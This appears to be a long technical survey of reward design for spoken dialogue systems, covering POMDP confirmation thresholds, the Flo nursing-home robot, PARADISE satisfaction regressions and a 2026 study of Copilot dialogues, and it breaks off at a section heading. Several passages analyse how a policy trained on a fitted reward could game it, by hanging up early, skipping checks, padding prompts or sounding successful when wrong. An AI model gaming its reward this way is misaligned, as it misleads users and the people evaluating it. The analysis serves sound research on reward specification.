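When a system can only answer or give up, a larger success reward makes it answer at lower confidence. When it can check first, a larger reward makes it require higher confidence to answer without checking, because a wrong answer forfeits the larger reward. With the failure penalty F at 10, raising the success reward S from 10 to 30 raises that threshold from 0.947 to 0.974.

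Discounting also reduces checking, because a confirmation delays the success reward. With the first row's rewards, the threshold is 0.942 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.89 at a factor of 0.9. At a factor of 0, only the next reward counts. A question then earns −1 and a submission earns 20b − 10 on average, so the system submits whenever its belief b is above 0.45.

Assuming that the recogniser never confuses yes and no changes the threshold only slightly. If it confuses them one time in five, the threshold falls from 0.947 to about 0.92, because a less reliable check is worth a little less. Such a system would still ask more questions overall, since poor recognition also keeps its beliefs lower.

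Two older designs are extreme cases of the formula. A manager that takes its state to be certain has b = 1, where submitting is worth 10 and confirming 9, so confirming always looks like a wasted turn. According to Frampton and Lemon, the flight-information system of Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert counted a call as successful if the system presented any data at all. This did no harm in a simulation without recognition errors, but on a noisy line it would reward right and wrong answers equally, and a system trained on it would never check anything.

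### From a confidence score to a belief

The threshold applies to the belief, not to the recogniser's confidence score. Williams, Poupart and Young (2005) point out in *Using Factored Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations* that earlier work had divided the score into bands such as low, medium and high, with no clear way to choose the boundaries. They use the score itself in the belief update instead.

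Suppose the recogniser returns "Lambertville" with a score that is nine times as likely when the caller wants Lambertville as when the caller wants something else. If the system's belief in Lambertville was already 0.7, perhaps because the caller had named it once before, Bayes' rule raises it to about 0.955 and the system submits. If the belief was 0.6, the same score raises it to about 0.931 and the system asks. A hand-written manager with one fixed threshold on the score would treat the two calls alike.

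This works only if the belief is accurate. Suppose the model behind the belief update is too optimistic about the recogniser, so that values with a belief of 0.96 are right only 85% of the time. The system submits them, although submitting is worth only 7 and confirming would have been worth 8.85. A designer who noticed the wrong answers might raise the penalty for a wrong submission, and the system would then confirm more often. But the higher penalty would not correct the model, and it would cause needless questions wherever the belief was accurate.

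It therefore matters how designers get the model. Williams and colleagues criticise two earlier POMDP systems for not separating how callers respond from the recogniser's mistakes, which made it unclear how to estimate either from data. Their own design models the two separately, so each can be estimated on its own.

### A robot in a nursing home

*Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) describes the earliest of those systems, a dialogue manager that ran on Florence Nightingale, or Flo, a prototype robot assistant for nursing homes. People could ask Flo for the time, their medication schedule or the television listings, or send it to the kitchen or the bedroom. Speech recognition was poor because the microphone was on the robot, some distance from the speaker. The model had 13 states for what the person might want and 20 actions, half of which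 were clarifying questions or confirmations.

The reward was 100 for an action that satisfied the request, about −1 for a clarifying question and −100 for most wrong actions. Roy and colleagues set an even larger penalty for moving the robot when nobody had asked for it, to distinguish "merely irritating" actions, such as an inappropriate reply, from those with real consequences, such as the robot leaving the room at the wrong time.

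Roy and colleagues compared the POMDP manager with an MDP manager built on the same model. Over 100 simulated dialogues, the POMDP manager earned an average reward of 230.7 per dialogue (standard deviation 77.4) and the MDP manager earned 49.7 (standard deviation 193.7). The averages per action were 18.6 and 3.8. The researchers call 18.6 the maximum for most actions and infer that the POMDP manager was right about 95% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with a reward of 100 for satisfying a request, but the comparison doesn't depend on it. The simulated people came from the model that the managers had planned with, so the result shows how well each manager maximised the reward but is weak evidence of how people would respond.

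Three people then tried both managers on the robot, in random order and without being told which was which. They labelled each action as correct (+100), OK (−1) or wrong (−100).

| | Errors per request, POMDP | Errors per request, MDP | Time per request, POMDP | Time per request, MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Person 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 1.86 |
| Person 3 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.63 | 1.42 |

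The recogniser understood the second person worst, and with that person the POMDP manager took longest and avoided the most errors. The two managers behaved much more alike with the third person, whom the recogniser understood well. One would expect this if caution depends on belief, since nobody had adjusted the manager for either person. Roy and colleagues say the trial is too preliminary to be a rigorous demonstration, and with three people the individual figures mean little.

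Even so, they concluded that their POMDP manager was "overly cautious" and asked too many verification questions, because it would not commit until it was completely certain. The reward largely explains this. With 100 for a right answer, −100 for a wrong one and −1 for a question, the formula gives a threshold of 0.995, and the higher penalty for movement raises it further. Relative to what is at stake, the penalty for a question is a tenth as large as in the Lambertville example. Solving the same problem more accurately would therefore probably not have prevented the excess questions.

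Their proposed remedy was to increase the penalty for each question as the dialogue goes on. Suppose the first question carries a penalty of 1 and the penalty doubles with each later question. With the other rewards unchanged, the robot would need a belief of 0.995 to skip the first question but only about 0.76 to skip the sixth. People would face fewer long series of questions. But the calls that reach a sixth question are mostly those with the worst recognition, and there the robot would be acting on a guess that is wrong almost one time in four. That might be acceptable for television listings, but a designer would want to leave robot movements out of the scheme.

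The robot wasn't always cautious, though. In a sample dialogue from Roy and colleagues, the recogniser returned "the kitchen hello" and the robot correctly went to the kitchen. Its belief at that point had an entropy of 1.184 bits. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and with 13 states this value means the most likely state had a probability of at most about 0.84. That is far below the implied threshold for this kind of action, which carried the heaviest penalty.

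The most likely explanation is the solution method. Solving the 13-state POMDP exactly was infeasible, and even a seven-state version took 729 seconds, compared with less than one second for an approximation. The approximation kept only the most likely state and the entropy of the belief. An entropy of 1 bit can mean that the belief is split evenly between two requests, or that one request has a probability of about 0.87 and the rest is spread thinly over the other twelve. The chance of error is 50% in the first case and 13% in the second, but the manager had to choose the same action in both if the most likely state was the same. Roy and colleagues argue that this rarely matters because the uncertainty usually follows a familiar pattern, in which ABC is mistaken for NBC and never for a request for coffee.

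In the sample dialogue, the belief was most spread out when the recogniser returned "what is like", and the robot asked the person to repeat the request. That seems the obvious thing to do, but its recorded reward is −100, the same as for a wrong answer. Roy and colleagues say clarifying questions are generally penalised only lightly, and they don't explain this exception.

Later systems used other approximations, and their learned policies also follow the threshold implied by the reward only roughly. Young and colleagues report that 750 to 1,000 grid points were enough for one Cambridge system with five features summarising the belief. If spread evenly, those points would give only about four levels for each feature, too few to distinguish a threshold of 0.95 from one of 0.99. Another algorithm they describe, natural actor-critic, learns a probability for each action, so near the threshold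 the system sometimes asks and sometimes submits.

### Confirming what the caller never said

Flo's reward distinguished right answers, wrong answers and everything in between. Williams and colleagues thought a reward should also reflect whether an action is appropriate at that point in the conversation. They raised the same objection to a 2001 system by Zhang and colleagues, which had fixed penalties for asking the caller to repeat, confirming and troubleshooting. A fixed penalty for confirming is the same whether the caller has just named a town or has not yet spoken.

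A system trained to save turns can have a good reason to confirm something that the caller never said. Suppose 60% of callers to a bus line want the airport, and the rewards are those of the Lambertville example. An open question costs 1 and, let us say, leaves the system with a belief of 0.8 in whatever it heard. It then confirms, which is worth 8.8 by the formula, so opening with the question is worth 7.8 in total. The system could instead open with "You want to go to the airport, is that right?" If the caller says yes, it submits and earns 10. If the caller says no, it asks the open question after all, worth 7.8. The expected reward of guessing first is

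$$-1 + 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 7.8 = 8.12$$

which is better than 7.8. On these figures, guessing pays whenever more than about 45% of callers want the same thing.

The system may or may not be wrong to open by asking callers to confirm that they want the airport. A shopkeeper who asks a regular customer "the usual?" does much the same, and most callers to this line would finish sooner. But the other 40% would be asked to confirm something they hadn't said, and might well conclude that the system had misheard them or wasn't listening. The turn penalty is the same for every question, so capturing this requires an extra penalty for confirming a value the caller hasn't mentioned. If 60% of callers are going to the airport, an extra penalty of more than 0.32 makes the open question the better opening. An extra penalty of 1.2 is enough however popular the airport is.

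The algorithm can penalise a confirmation of an unmentioned value only if the state records what the caller has mentioned, and Flo's state recorded only what the person wanted. Williams and colleagues therefore added a component for the state of the dialogue from the caller's standpoint, including whether the system has already requested or confirmed a piece of information. Later Cambridge systems similarly divided the state into the caller's goal, the caller's last utterance and the history of the dialogue.

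Roy and colleagues' proposal of rising question costs has the same requirement, because the state would have to keep count of the questions.

The system can't be certain what the caller has mentioned either, since a value may come from a recognition error, so it weights the penalty by its belief. In the Stanhope call, NJFun asked about a zoo that the caller had never mentioned. If such questions carried an extra penalty of 2, the expected extra penalty for confirming a value with belief b would be 2(1 − b), and confirming would be worth 6 + 3b instead of 8 + b. The threshold for submitting without a check would barely move, from 0.947 to 0.941. At a belief of 0.3, however, confirming would be worth 6.9 instead of 8.3, making another open question relatively more attractive. The penalty therefore mostly discourages the system from confirming poor guesses.

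Some other inappropriate actions don't need a penalty of their own. Young and colleagues mention systems that can greet the caller in the middle of a dialogue, because the simplest way to list candidate actions is to include every type at every point. A bare greeting takes a turn and gains no information, so under the usual reward the best policy never repeats it, and a system that does has probably not finished learning. But a repeated "How may I help you?" works as an open question and gets the same reward as a better-phrased one, so the reward doesn't steer the algorithm toward the better phrasing.

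### Tests against hand-written managers

Comparisons between learned and hand-written managers depend on how the designer set the hand-written manager's thresholds. Paek objects that researchers usually compare the two by average or total reward, although nobody has optimised the hand-written manager for that reward. He argues that researchers should first tune any hand-set confidence threshold to maximise the same reward.

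In the Lambertville example, suppose a hand-written manager submits at any belief above 0.75 and the caller's town has a belief of 0.85. With a turn cost of 1, submitting is worth 7 and confirming 8.85, so a learned manager beats the hand-written one by 1.85 on that call. With a turn cost of 4, submitting is still worth 7 but confirming is worth only 5.4, so the hand-written manager is already optimal. Its designer may have valued callers' time more than the researchers did when they set the reward, so a higher score for the learned manager doesn't show whose turn cost was right.

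Williams and colleagues partly answered this objection before Paek's paper appeared. They show how to convert a hand-written policy into a POMDP policy, so that both run on the same model and receive the same reward. They also give a simple way to improve the hand-written policy with elements of POMDP solution methods, so that a designer can start from a policy that makes sense to people and then refine it using the reward. In simulations on a small test problem, the POMDP manager outperformed both the MDP and the hand-written managers, but the conversion doesn't tune the hand-written policy before the comparison. In *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, Williams (2010) calls the systems that first validated the POMDP approach "toy" dialogue systems.

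The simulated test of the Cambridge tourist-information system was larger, and it separates the effect of keeping a full belief from the effect of learning the policy, which other comparisons mix together. It compared three managers, all scored with the usual reward. The first was a conventional hand-written manager that used only the most likely interpretation of what the caller said. The second kept a full belief but followed a hand-written policy, and the third kept the same belief and followed a learned policy. Each manager ran 5,000 simulated dialogues at every noise level, with up to about half of the concepts wrong.

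At low error rates all three managers did equally well. At higher error rates both managers that tracked a belief did clearly better than the conventional one, so part of the advantage came from tracking the belief rather than from the reward. The learned policy also did better than the hand-written policy with the same belief. This second gain is the better evidence for optimising a reward, but it is also the one Paek's objection applies to, because the hand-written policy may have balanced checking and speed differently.

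Young and colleagues also report tests in which paid subjects did better with POMDP systems than with hand-written or MDP ones. The evidence closest to real use comes from the 2010 Spoken Dialogue Challenge, in which members of the public called a live bus information service in Pittsburgh. The hand-written baseline, which its developers had refined over a long period, succeeded slightly more often when word error rates were low, but two POMDP systems developed in much less time succeeded more often when error rates were high. This analysis related only success to the error rate and didn't measure how many extra questions the POMDP systems asked. A manager as cautious as Flo's would therefore look good on the same measure.

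## Fitting the weights to user satisfaction with PARADISE

PARADISE (PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation) estimates the weights from callers' opinions, rather than having designers decide how much of a caller's time a completed task is worth. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) developed it at AT&T Labs to compare dialogue systems. People use a system and fill in a satisfaction survey, and a linear regression estimates how much task success and each kind of cost contributed to their ratings. The resulting weighted sum, called the performance function, has the same form as a reward.

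The starting point for PARADISE was a 1995 comparison of two train-timetable systems by Danieli and Gerbino. Agent A explicitly confirmed what it had heard, while Agent B included its confirmations in the next question. Agent A completed more transactions and had fewer repairs, but its dialogues were about twice as long. Danieli and Gerbino couldn't tell whether A's reliability or B's speed mattered more.

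### Measuring success with kappa

The evaluator first describes the task as a list of attributes with their possible values. In a simplified timetable task, the attributes are departure city and arrival city (Milano, Roma, Torino or Trento), morning or evening, and the time of the train. The list covers what the caller and the system have to tell each other but not how, so the same test works for systems with very different strategies. Each test caller receives a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano. After the call, the evaluator compares the values exchanged with the scenario's correct ones.

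Some matches would occur by luck, particularly when an attribute has only two possible values. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}, \qquad P(E) = \sum_i \left(\frac{t_i}{T}\right)^2$$

P(A) is the proportion of values that match, and P(E) is the proportion expected to match by chance. In the second formula, t<sub>i</sub> is how often value i appears in the scenarios and T is the total number of values. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

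Walker and colleagues made up results for 100 calls to each agent, loosely following Danieli and Gerbino's. Each call has four attributes, so there are 400 values to check per agent. P(E) is 0.079 for both agents. Agent A got 318 values right, so P(A) is 0.795 and κ is 0.777. Agent B got 59% right, so its κ is 0.555.

Pooling all four attributes slightly inflates κ, as Walker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. For the departure city alone, P(E) is 0.265 and Agent A's κ is 0.70. Kappa is also the same for a slow train and an express if both fit the scenario. Walker and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using a success measure designed for the task instead.

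### Putting costs on one scale

A cost is anything the evaluator thinks a system should keep low, such as the number of utterances, the elapsed time or the number of repairs. In the sample dialogues, Agent A needs 23 utterances, 10 of them repairs. Agent B needs 10 utterances, one of which counts as half a repair because the caller's "No, I want to leave from Torino in the evening" corrects one value and supplies another.

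Kappa, seconds and utterances have different units, so the method converts each measure to a Z score, its distance from the average in standard deviations:

$$N(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x}$$

The performance function is then

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\, N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\, N(c_i)$$

where c<sub>i</sub> are the costs, and the regression chooses α and the w<sub>i</sub> so that the function predicts satisfaction as closely as possible.

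### Sixteen invented callers

The paper's worked example has eight imaginary callers for each agent, who rate their satisfaction from 1 to 6:

| Caller | Agent | κ | Repairs | Utterances | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 30 | 46 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 30 | 50 | 2 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 30 | 52 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 20 | 40 | 3 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 10 | 23 | 4 |
| 6 | A | 1 | 36 | 50 | 2 |
| 7 | A | 0.46 | 30 | 75 | 1 |
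| 8 | A | 0.19 | 30 | 60 | 1 |
| 9 | B | 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | B | 1 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 11 | B | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| 12 | B | 1 | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| 13 | B | 0.19 | 18 | 45 | 1 |
| 14 | B | 0.46 | 22 | 50 | 1 |
| 15 | B | 0.19 | 18 | 34 | 2 |
| 16 | B | 0.46 | 18 | 40 | 2 |

A κ of 0.46 means that two of the four values were right, and 0.19 means that one was.

A regression with all three measures finds only κ and repairs significant, so Walker and colleagues drop utterances and fit again. With two predictors the weights follow from three correlations. Satisfaction correlates with κ at 0.596 and with repairs at −0.877, and κ correlates with repairs at −0.252. The weight on κ is

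$$\alpha = \frac{0.596 - (-0.252)(-0.877)}{1 - 0.252^2} = 0.40$$

The subtraction removes the part of κ's correlation that comes from successful calls also having fewer repairs. The same formula with the roles exchanged gives −0.78 for repairs, so

$$\text{Performance} = 0.40\,N(\kappa) - 0.78\,N(\text{repairs})$$

Together the two measures explain 92% of the variance in satisfaction ratings across callers. In real calls, the share explained is never close to this high.

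Agent A's average performance is −0.44 and Agent B's is 0.44. Walker and colleagues call the difference a trend because it has p < 0.07. Agent B's lead also depends on the data they made up. Danieli and Gerbino had found fewer repairs with Agent A, but in the table A averages 27 repairs and B about 10.

To use the function as a reward, a designer has to undo the normalisation. Dividing each weight by its measure's standard deviation (0.348 for κ and 12.3 for repairs) gives 1.15κ − 0.063 × repairs, plus a constant that is the same for every call and so can't affect the policy. Scaled up so that success is worth 20, this is

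$$20\,\kappa - 1.1 \times \text{repairs}$$

This function resembles the usual reward of 20 for success and −1 per turn, but the data are invented, so the resemblance is a coincidence, and the function penalizes only repairs. Agent A's advantage of 0.17 in κ offsets about three repairs, and A had 17 more than the other agent.

Walker and colleagues also apply the weights to parts of a call. For the stretch in which the system repairs a wrong departure city, they calculate a performance of −0.28 for Agent A's strategy and 0.45 for Agent B's, and conclude that a system that can use either strategy should use B's. This assumes that whatever predicts satisfaction with a whole call also predicts it for a part, which they say still needs testing. The main practical advantage of the method is that once the weights are known, a designer can score any number of new calls from the log without collecting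 more ratings.

### Functions fitted to real systems

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, fitted functions for two working systems. ELVIS gave people telephone access to their email, and TOOT gave them Amtrak train times. Walker and colleagues also proposed using such a function as feedback for a system to learn from, and ELVIS was later trained on one.

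Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, count the 1998 work among several studies in which the recogniser's accuracy was an outstanding predictor of satisfaction. Accuracy is an awkward term to include in a reward, because a dialogue manager can't improve the recogniser but can choose questions whose answers are easy to recognise. It could raise its score by asking yes-or-no questions, whether or not callers wanted them.

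The largest application was the DARPA Communicator programme, in which American research groups built telephone systems for planning trips. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Walker, Passonneau and Boland (2001) used the standard log measures to explain 37% of the variance in satisfaction over 662 calls. Adding labels for what each utterance did in the dialogue raised the variance explained by another five percentage points.

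Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues (2002), in *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, compared those calls, made in 2000, with 1,242 more from 2001. In 2000 recruited subjects called nine systems over a few days, mostly to book set trips. In 2001 frequent travellers each used one of eight systems over six months, often for trips they were really taking. The survey was the same in both years and gave a score from 5 to 25. The table shows the weights:

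| Measure | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Task duration | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Length of system turns (seconds in 2000, words in 2001) | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Sentence recognition (accuracy in 2000, errors in 2001) | 0.21 | −0.17 |
| Overlaps between system and user | – | −0.15 |
| Words per user turn | – | 0.04 |
| Variance explained | 38% | 27% |

The Communicator researchers stress that the four most important factors were the same in both years, and they attribute the poorer fit to more varied tasks and users. The agreement is good evidence about what matters to callers, but a reward also needs the factors' relative weights. With both factors measured in standard deviations, task completion had nearly three times the weight of duration in 2000, but only about three quarters of its weight in 2001. A system designed with the 2000 weights would therefore have accepted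 longer calls to complete a task than one designed with the 2001 weights.

Some of the change may reflect harder trips rather than how callers value their time. The 2001 calls included trips with several legs, a hotel and a hire car, which took longer and left people less satisfied. Duration then partly measures how hard the trip was, which no policy can change.

More surprisingly, callers were more satisfied when the system used more words per turn, perhaps because its turns are longer when it has flights to read out. A reward function that included this positive weight would encourage the system to pad every prompt.

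### When a policy trains on the function

The usual reward got some of its authority from PARADISE, because success and length were often strong predictors of satisfaction. But a regression describes only calls made with the strategies the systems had at the time. Training changes the strategy, and the new policy may lower a dialogue cost, such as length, in a way that no caller in the data experienced.

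The performance function fitted in the worked example overrates calls that end at once. Suppose a system answers and hangs up immediately. No values match, so κ is −0.09, and there are no repairs. The function gives this call 0.22, which is a satisfaction of just over 3 on the scale of 1 to 6. The average rating in the table is 2.75, and the four callers who got exactly the right train after 30 or more repairs gave a 1 or a 2. A policy trained on this function would give up on any caller who needed more than about 20 repairs, even if it were certain to succeed in the end. Real callers would hardly give a 3 to a system that hung up on them, but the regression cannot capture this because all sixteen callers had a proper conversation.

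Repairs also have their own cause, which is the system mishearing something. A policy could reduce them by never asking callers whether it had heard correctly. Kappa would fall, but each repair avoided would offset part of the loss.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič provide a real case of a weight that vanished when the dialogue manager changed. They were building a weather-information service and ran two Wizard-of-Oz trials, in which a hidden person does part of the system's work. In the first trial, with 76 users, the person both interpreted the speech and managed the dialogue. In the second, with 68 users, a new program managed the dialogue and the person only interpreted speech. The fitted functions for satisfaction were:

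$$\text{Trial 1: } -0.69\,N(\text{no-data replies}) - 0.16\,N(\text{redirections})$$

$$\text{Trial 2: } -0.30\,N(\text{share of checks}) + 0.18\,N(\kappa) - 0.23\,N(\text{elapsed time})$$

A no-data reply tells the user that the forecast isn't available, and a redirection points to a forecast that is. The two performance functions share no terms. They explained 44% and 18% of the variance in user satisfaction at first, and 58% and 26% after Hajdinjak and Mihelič removed about a tenth of the data as outliers.

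Neither function would make a good reward. The first would teach a system to avoid telling users that it has no forecast. The second penalises checking, but it comes from a trial in which a person did the listening and hardly anything needed checking. On a noisy telephone line, a system trained on it would check too little. Hajdinjak and Mihelič deliberately used a human listener because they think recognition errors hide the smaller effects of the dialogue manager. That is a sensible way to study a dialogue manager, but the weights come from a service without recognition errors, the main problem that real managers have to deal with.

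The 1997 paper itself warned against carrying a function over to other systems or tasks and recommended estimating it repeatedly to see which factors hold up. A designer can follow this advice by training a policy, collecting new ratings and refitting the weights. But users have to go through bad calls before the regression can score them as bad, and each round needs rated calls. One later PARADISE study collected 544 dialogues with 42 hours of speech, according to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019).

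Varying the strategy at random also helps. If chance decides which callers get confirmations, a difference in their ratings is an effect of the confirmations. Randomly assigning callers to whole systems, as in the worked example, makes the comparison between A and B causal in the same way. It doesn't make the weights causal, because they also depend on differences between callers of the same agent.

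Most evidence suggests that functions fitted to one service do not carry over well to another. *Towards generic quality prediction models for spoken dialogue systems* (Möller, 2005) found that changing either the user group or the system's configuration significantly affected how well such models predicted. *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems* (Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues, 2009) reported that nobody had found a common model for different systems and users. A learned policy changes the system's configuration, so the function used to train it is likely to predict satisfaction less well for the new system than for the old one.

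### The straight-line assumption

The performance function adds its terms, so a repair lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the call succeeds. The 1997 paper assumes this because success and the various costs appear to contribute independently, but acknowledges that new data might show otherwise.

Even in the paper's invented data, satisfaction doesn't fall at a constant rate with repairs. Among the ten callers who got everything right, each repair goes with a drop of about 0.12 points in satisfaction. Among the six who didn't, the drop is about 0.05, partly because most of them had already given the lowest rating and couldn't go lower. Invented ratings aren't evidence about real callers, but real ratings probably flatten out too, because any survey has a lowest score. The paper suggests transforming the data or adding interaction terms, such as one for repairs in failed calls.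 Both are standard statistical methods, but each added term gives the designer another weight to estimate from the same few hundred calls.

When the fitted function is used as a reward, its linearity matters most at the extremes, because a trained policy will go to extremes if doing so increases the reward. A line fitted to calls of 8 to 75 utterances can be quite wrong about user satisfaction with a call of two.

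### Overlapping measures

Long calls tend to have many repairs, and in the worked example the two correlate at 0.91. When predictors overlap this much, small changes in the data can shift the weights a lot. Hajdinjak and Mihelič recommend removing the less significant of any two measures that correlate above 0.7. In their own trials they found some such pairs unexpectedly, such as missing responses and help messages.

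This stabilises the weights and is good enough for prediction, where it hardly matters which of two near-duplicates stays in. For a reward, the choice matters a lot. Utterances are actually the best single predictor of satisfaction in the worked example, with a correlation of −0.91. A regression on κ and utterances, without repairs, gives

$$\text{Performance} = 0.23\,N(\kappa) - 0.81\,N(\text{utterances})$$

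and explains 87% of the variance, almost as much as the published function. Trained on the published version, a system could ask any number of ordinary questions for nothing, as only repairs carry a charge. Trained on this one, it would have to hurry.

The weight on κ in this version would also just miss the usual 5% significance level (p is about 0.07). An evaluator who had logged utterances but not repairs, and who followed the method's rule of keeping only significant terms, would have dropped task success altogether. The function would then measure only length, and the best policy would be to end every call immediately. Sixteen callers are too few for such decisions, but the rule works the same way in larger samples. It drops any term whose effect the data can't establish, even if the designer has other grounds for knowing that the term matters.

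Task success is especially likely to drop out of the fitted model when a system is good. If nearly all callers succeed, κ barely varies, so it can explain little of why some callers are happier than others. In Hajdinjak and Mihelič's two trials the average κ was 0.94 and 0.98, and they note that it lacked its usual significance. This doesn't mean that their users were indifferent to getting the right forecast.

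### Adding up the survey

The eight questions in the original PARADISE survey ask whether the system was easy to understand, whether it understood the user, whether the message was easy to find, whether the pace was right, whether the user knew what to say, how often the system was slow, whether it worked as expected, and whether the user would use it regularly when away from their desk. The satisfaction score is the sum of the answers.

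According to Hajdinjak and Mihelič, Hone and Graham argued in 2000 that the user satisfaction questions rest on neither theory nor careful empirical work. Adding up the answers makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing, and nobody had shown that. The clarity of the speech synthesiser and the pace of the dialogue are fairly different, and the dialogue manager is responsible only for the pace.

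Hajdinjak and Mihelič partly addressed this by summing only the four survey answers that they thought reflected the dialogue manager, which were understanding the user, ease of finding the message, speed of response and working as expected. The explained variance rose from 26% to 46% in the second trial, but only from 58% to 59% in the first. They also chose these four partly because the regression could predict them, so a better fit isn't surprising.

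Their results for single questions suggest that users don't judge each question separately. In the first trial, the number of no-data replies was the strongest predictor of the answers to all five questions they report, including whether the system's speech was easy to understand. A missing forecast doesn't make speech less clear, so annoyed users probably marked everything down. Hajdinjak and Mihelič favor the explanation that the answers do reflect the difference between the two dialogue managers, because the significant predictors changed so sharply between trials. If annoyance affects all the answers, their sum is a reasonable measure of overall mood but of little use for finding the cause of a complaint.

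### How much success and costs leave out

Sebastian Möller tested how well a conversation's log reflects users' opinions of it. For *Parameters for Quantifying the Interaction with Spoken Dialogue Telephone Services* (2005), 24 people each had three conversations with a prototype that controlled lamps, blinds and a video recorder. A person stood in for the speech recogniser. Möller extracted 64 measures from each conversation, and the users answered 37 questions about it.

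No single measure had a correlation above about 0.6 with any of the answers, and for overall quality the highest was 0.42. A conversation's actual duration was barely related to how long it seemed to the user. That is a problem for the turn penalty, which is meant to spare callers conversations that feel long. Expert judgments of task success were also only weakly related to whether users thought they had succeeded.

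Möller then fitted PARADISE-style models. The table gives the share of variance they explained, depending on whether an expert or the user judged task success:

| Predicted rating | 64 measures, expert | 64 measures, user | 5 measures, expert | 5 measures, user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 24.7% | 40.9% | 9.1% | 31.0% |
| User satisfaction | 40.9% | 40.9% | 2.2% | 8.6% |
| Average of all 37 answers | 42.0% | 45.9% | 13.3% | 30.5% |

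He considers the best of these results comparable to those Walker and colleagues reported, but too low for logged measures to replace asking people. A model limited to five measures, chosen to resemble the original PARADISE set, loses most of its predictive power unless one of them is the user's own opinion of success.

That exception is somewhat suspect because someone who is pleased with a system will tend to say both that it was good and that it did the job, so part of the fit comes from using one opinion to predict another. The 1998 studies and the Communicator trials also used the caller's view of whether the task was complete. A policy trained on perceived success can raise its reward by sounding as if it had completed the task, even when it has not.

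Satisfaction may depend on things other than success and costs. *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to library calls between people. Success and costs alone predicted satisfaction poorly. It helped somewhat to add how often the speakers spoke at the same time when they weren't talking about the task, presumably a sign of rapport. It also helped somewhat to add the number of requests without a specific book in mind, which reflects how often the librarian found a book for somebody with only a vague wish.

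Callers may want less rapport from a machine, so this is weaker evidence about dialogue systems than Möller's. But the overlaps show why a measure can't have a fixed meaning. In the 2001 Communicator calls, more overlap went with lower satisfaction, probably because callers talked over the system's prompts out of impatience, whereas people may talk over a librarian out of friendliness.

A weak predictor of user satisfaction can still be useful. A function that explains 30% of the variance in satisfaction for individual calls may rank two systems correctly over a thousand calls, since the differences between callers average out. This works for comparing existing systems, which is what PARADISE was for. Averaging doesn't help with training a policy, because a policy that exploits an error in the function does so on every call.

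### The method in 2026

PARADISE is still a standard reference, and researchers have applied it beyond telephone tasks. *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (2021) applies it to social chat systems from Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, which aim for longer conversations rather than shorter ones. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) lists it as the early method for estimating satisfaction, but argues that a rating for a whole conversation can't show which turn pleased or annoyed the user, a problem that per-turn quality estimates are meant to address.

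Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues applied PARADISE to programmers' dialogues with a large language model in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, presented at the SIGDIAL dialogue conference in August 2026. The programmers used GitHub's Copilot assistant to judge whether a medical-records program met requirements drawn from HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. For each requirement, the assistant had to say how far the program met it, why, and where in the code. After quality checks, 34 dialogues with 406 turns remained.

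Participants agreed with the assistant in 91% to 94% of their ratings, but its answers were poor when measured against the judgment of two experts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.38 for how far the program met the requirement and 0.20 for the location in the code. For a requirement about creating passwords, the assistant pointed to the code for resetting them, and the participant strongly agreed.

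The researchers then regressed satisfaction on 21 candidate measures from 32 of the dialogues, and three survived:

$$-0.58\,N(\text{words per response}) - 0.49\,N(\text{information-giving turns}) + 0.42\,N(\text{proactive turns})$$

Task success dropped out at the last step.

The regression is much weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. With 21 predictors and 32 dialogues, even random numbers would explain about two thirds of the variance on average before any elimination, so a few random predictors could easily survive it. The measures overlap here too. The researchers interpreted the second term as a dislike of being swamped with information, but it may just reflect a dislike of long dialogues. Information-giving turns correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns, which the researchers had removed for that reason. The first term also has the opposite sign to the 2001 Communicator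 result, where callers were happier with wordier systems.

The 1998 paper offered its functions as feedback for learning, but the 2026 slides include the warning "Do not optimize an agent against this function." The researchers expect that doing so would make wrong answers more convincing without making the assistant more accurate. The warning holds even if the three weights are unreliable, because it follows from the ratings. When people approve of nine answers in ten though most are wrong, even a careful fit to their ratings can't produce a reward that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

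## What learned policies did with real callers

Researchers trained a system on a fitted satisfaction function a quarter of a century before the 2026 slides warned against doing so. In 2000 Marilyn Walker, one of the developers of PARADISE, published a trial in which ELVIS, the telephone email reader, learned its policy from such a function and then served new callers. NJFun's builders reported a trial with a much simpler reward in 2002. In a third trial, in 2011, researchers tested a music player for cars, using a reward they had fitted to conversations in which a hidden person played the part of the system.

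All three teams also recorded measures that the reward left out, such as callers' opinions or call length. If a reward captures what makes a call good, these measures should improve as the reward rises, or at least not get worse. Only 6, 21 and 17 people tested the learned policies, so the trials could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

### Why ELVIS had no simple reward

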